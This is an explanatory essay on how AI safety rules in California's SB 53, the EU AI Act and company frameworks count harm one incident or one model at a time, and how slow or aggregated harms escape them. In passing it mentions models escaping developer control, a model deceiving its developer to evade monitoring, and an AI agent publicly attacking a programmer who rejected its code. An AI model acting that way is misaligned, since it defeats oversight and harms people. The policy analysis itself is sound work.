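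Public offices could adapt the idea of a bank stress test by regularly testing what their staff can do without AI. A benefits agency could switch off its AI for a week each year, with a backup ready, and record how many claims its staff decided correctly. Suppose they handled 80 per cent of the normal workload in 2027 and 10 per cent in 2032. The agency might be serving the public better than ever on ordinary days, but if its AI began to treat some claimants unfairly in 2032, officials could not switch it off without leaving most claimants unpaid.

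## AI safety rules that count one incident or one model at a time

Lawmakers and AI companies wrote most of their current safety rules with sudden disasters in mind. California's law counts the harm from a single incident, while the European Union's code of practice and the companies' own frameworks mostly assess one model at a time. A slow loss of skill or influence, or a large number of small frauds, would rarely cross any of their thresholds.

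### What counts as a catastrophe in California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The definition applies only if the incident involves the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

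Suppose 200,000 criminals, acting separately, each use an AI agent to steal $10,000. A single theft of $1.1 billion would count under the $1 billion threshold, but none of these thefts would, even though they total $2 billion.

An earlier draft of SB 53 might have covered a linked series of frauds. The version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), set the threshold for human harm at more than 100 people but applied it to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law lowered the threshold to more than 50 people and kept only "single incident" from that phrase.

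Developers must report *critical safety incidents* to the state within 15 days, and some of these have a lower threshold. If a developer loses control of a model, one resulting death or injury is enough. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only once it leads to death or injury. The July draft counted any theft of weights.

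From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that combines the incidents it has reviewed. Its total will include only events that were each serious enough to qualify on their own. Another agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered, but it doesn't have to reconsider what harm counts.

### Serious incidents and systemic risk in Europe

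The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold for a *serious incident*. Article 3 defines this as any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or to serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment. The definition also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Every serious injury should therefore lead to its own report, but a harm that isn't serious for any one person may lead to none, however many people it affects.

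The Act also defines a *widespread infringement* as a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries. One example is the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three countries at once. The category can cover many small harms together, but only if the practice is already illegal.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the Code's reporting rules. A company must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of its resolution. If a harm never ended, the company would have to send 13 updates a year and would never file a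 final report.

The Act's definition of *systemic risk* looks better suited to gradual harm. It includes risks to public health, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" that can spread at scale. The Code lists compounding effects and difficulty of reversal among the features that contribute to such a risk. However, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) points out that the Code specifies only four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber abilities and harmful manipulation. Companies must consider other risks too, but the Code focuses on those four.

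The definition also requires the risk to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues object that older models can do widespread harm too. For example, models tend to present false statements as fact less often as they improve, so it is hard to call this harm specific to the best ones. A model could also stop counting as a systemic risk because a rival released a better one, even if just as many people still used it.

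Companies that follow the Code decide before each release whether the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to do this. They also cited estimates that within a few years hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If 200 models each had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the combined chance would be about 2 per cent. A government might not accept that combined risk, even if each company could reasonably accept the risk from its own model.

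### Company thresholds and a common unit of harm

AI companies set their own thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's April 2025 framework gives a "High" cyber rating to a model that can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework applies its threshold to a model that would help attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold, then removed the category from its policy in February 2026.

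Two months later, these differences affected how two models were classified. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI rated its cyber capability High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber capability.

Anterola and colleagues propose to compare models by the harm they would be expected to add in a year. For each kind of attack,

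expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, summed over all kinds of attack.

In one illustration, public access to a model like Mythos Preview leads to 16 million extra attempts a year to steal passwords and take over accounts. If 12 per cent succeed and each costs the victim $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. That is about 19 times California's $1 billion threshold, although the loss from each theft is only one hundred-thousandth of it. Adding the other kinds of attack brings the total to $67.9 billion, 73 per cent of which comes from common, low-skill attacks.

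These figures are rough. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and scaled them to an estimate of world cybercrime that could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They also left out AI's help to defenders. But even if better defence cancelled out all the low-skill attacks, their central estimate would still be about $18 billion.

The proposal sets no legal limit based on these sums. For cyberattacks, a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the simulated attack at all. For biological weapons, the evidence was too limited to set a threshold. For AI that speeds up AI research, the threshold would be progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the earlier trend.

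### Many models under the same limit

Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a reference point for one model's expected harm. To keep the harm below that level, a company offering a model like Mythos Preview would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what they would have if the model were public. It could, for example, check customers' identities and monitor their use.

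That still doesn't determine the total harm. Suppose ten companies each release a model that adds $0.9 billion of expected harm a year. The total is $9 billion a year if different attackers use each model, but it may be little more than $0.9 billion if the same attackers would have used any of the ten. The actual total is probably somewhere between.

How much harm is attributed to a model depends on the baseline. Anterola and colleagues compare each model with a world without AI, so adding up the results for ten models could count the same attack ten times. Comparing each model with those already on sale would avoid this, but then each release would seem to add little to the harm that earlier ones had made possible. OpenAI's framework takes other developers' behaviour into account through what it calls "marginal risk". Its threshold for biological weapons, by contrast, compares a model with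 the tools available in 2021, and that baseline doesn't change when a competitor releases something dangerous.

A limit on the total across models would be much stricter. If ten models like Mythos Preview served separate attackers and shared an allowance of $1 billion equally, each could add only $0.1 billion. Each company would then have to reduce access to about 0.15 per cent of the public level, a tenth of what it could offer with the whole allowance.

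Anthropic has described safety as "a collective action problem" because the overall risk depends on several developers. But Anterola and colleagues found no body that could enforce even a shared threshold for single models. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own safety frameworks, but it lets each developer choose the thresholds in its framework.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

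Gomez and colleagues examined whether reporting rules would pick out the right incidents. They designed their own procedure, drawing on the AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance, and tested it on ten incidents. They then used the results to look for similar weaknesses in the laws, rather than running cases through each existing law.

The procedure has eight criteria. Assessors first ask whether AI helped cause the incident and whether it is within scope. A few events, such as the theft of a model's weights, go straight to international authorities. For the rest, assessors ask whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it has caused permanent damage that affects other countries. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a wider weakness. The outcome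 is escalation, a lesser alert or no international response.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude for espionage | Escalate | On the list for immediate action |
| Users made sexualised deepfakes with Grok | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Russian agency funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Linked cases crossed borders |
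| Russian network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Linked cases crossed borders |
| Platform for AI agents exposed its database | Alert | Near miss |
| AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Signalled a wider risk |
| Police stopped an alleged ricin plot | No response | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Army reportedly used AI to choose targets | No response | Military use excluded |
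| OpenAI allegedly failed to report a future school attacker's chats | No response | AI did not cause the attack |

The procedure worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause. It worked less well for warnings. In the school case, OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged violent conversations with the attacker beforehand. Earlier action might have saved lives, but a rule whose first test is whether AI caused the harm does not cover a failure to pass on a warning.

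The deepfakes were also difficult because no single image was severe enough to escalate. At the peak, thousands of users acting independently made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour with Grok, xAI's chatbot, without the consent of the people shown. Gomez and colleagues rated a single image at level 2 or 3 for severity, and escalation requires level 4, so the case qualified only because they assessed the images together.

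Even then, the severity scale fitted badly. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any one category. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine those scores, so the assessors seem to have decided to escalate based on their view of the whole case. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that others might judge differently. Ten incidents are also too few to show how often such a procedure would fail.

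Existing laws would also have been hard to apply to the deepfakes. The images fit none of the three kinds of behaviour on California's list. The AI Act covers breaches of fundamental rights, but Gomez and colleagues argue that nobody has turned those rights into indicators a developer could check in its own data.

### An alarm that never stops or never starts

Psychological harm from chatbots continues week after week among users in many countries. A rule that triggers an alarm whenever harm affects many people across borders would therefore trigger one every day, and officials would soon learn to ignore it. If they raised the threshold until the alarms stopped, the harm could grow a good deal before triggering another.

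Gomez and colleagues found this flaw in their own procedure as well as in SB 53 and the AI Act, all of which are designed to detect events that start and finish. They borrow two remedies from financial regulators, who have dealt with similar problems for years.

### Grouping incidents with the same cause

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to count computer failures together when they share a root cause. Its thresholds for a major incident include losses above €100,000, more than 100,000 affected clients and a duration of more than 24 hours.

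Suppose a fault in a bank's payment software causes 40 brief failures, each costing €5,000. No single failure reaches a €100,000 threshold, but together they cost €200,000. Grouping them also gives the bank a reason to repair the software instead of restarting it after each failure.

The result depends on how far back the bank looks. If the failures came once a month and the bank combined only those from the past six months, its total would never exceed €30,000. American wetland permits have five-year terms, which hide past losses in the same way.

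Grouping AI incidents would be harder. Gomez and colleagues suggest grouping those that share a technical fault, a model capability or a context of use. A regulator would need data from several developers to notice the same problem in different products, and even that might not be enough. The AI companies' combined data would not have revealed the pattern in the Russian campaigns, which intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered. A shared cause is also the wrong test when harms from different causes add up. For example, a teenager might use three chatbots with unrelated flaws and lose a little sleep because of each.

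### Watching for a change in the rate

The other remedy is *tolerance-based monitoring*. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every month, so it doesn't treat each case as an emergency. It compares its losses with a baseline and raises the alarm when they exceed a set tolerance.

Suppose 10 in every 100,000 users of a chatbot show signs of a particular kind of distress each week, and the developer must alert a regulator if the rate rises more than 20 per cent above that baseline. The usual rate doesn't trigger an alert. If a faulty update raises the rate to 15 in every 100,000, the developer has to report it that week and can withdraw the update.

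The developer has to check enough users to tell a real change from chance. If it checked only 100,000 a week, chance would produce 13 or more cases in about one week in five, whereas with 10 million, chance would almost never trigger an alert.

Slow growth is harder to catch. Suppose the rate rises by 1 per cent a month. With a fixed baseline of 10, it passes the 20 per cent tolerance in the nineteenth month. But if the developer resets the baseline to the current rate every January, the rate never gets more than about 13 per cent above it, so there is no alert. After ten years, the rate is 33, more than three times its starting level. If the developer resets the baseline every three months, even growth of 6 per cent a month goes unreported, although the rate doubles in a year.

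Anterola and colleagues use a fixed baseline for their AI research threshold. If the baseline included recent years, a steady acceleration would keep raising it, and progress might never appear unusually fast.

Sometimes a developer has good reason to change the baseline, such as a better detector that finds cases the old one missed. The developer could then run the new detector on stored data from earlier years, so that the comparison still goes back to the start. A fixed baseline doesn't show whether the original 10 cases were acceptable, so regulators would need to decide that separately. They would also have to track the number of people affected as well as the rate.

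Nobody could yet run such a system across the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have published occasional studies of troubling conversations, but the studies measured different things, so their results can't be combined. Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on common categories of harm first, then measuring them continuously, and only then setting tolerances. They also favour mandatory reporting, because developers hold most of the early evidence and have little incentive to share it.

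### The case for counting single incidents

Rules about single incidents are easier to follow and enforce than rules about slow harms. A company can usually tell whether 51 people were hurt in one event, and investigators can examine its records to see what the model did. For a slow harm, investigators might have to separate the effect of one chatbot from those of loneliness, other products and chance. It would be unfair to fine a company for failing to report something it had no reliable way to detect.

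Hacker and colleagues describe a similar concern that arose during negotiations over the European Code. Some people wanted the Code to focus on extreme dangers, while others wanted it to give equal attention to harms such as discrimination. The wider approach might have protected more people now, but it would have made companies' duties less certain and their costs harder to predict.

A law against sudden catastrophe doesn't have to cover every other harm. SB 53's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so separate rules can address slower damage. The EU's Digital Services Act already does this for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess risks from illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, and public health and children, including behavioural addiction. They must assess these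 risks even if the harm doesn't come from one event or from the most advanced technology.

Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act does. It also suits the deepfakes better, because Grok was built into the social network X, where the images could spread.

But the Digital Services Act regulates platforms and search engines, not AI models themselves. A chatbot that isn't part of a large platform or search engine can fall outside it, although Hacker and colleagues report that the Commission was considering whether to bring in ChatGPT's search function. For a model built into a covered platform, the AI Act presumes that the developer has met its duties if the platform has met its own, unless significant new risks emerge. This presumption avoids duplicate paperwork, but a harm could go unexamined if the platform assumed that the developer had dealt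 with it. Hacker and colleagues would require a joint assessment of the model and the platform.

The platform law also covers each company's service separately, so ten platforms that each reduce a teenager's sleep by five minutes a night could all report a small effect.
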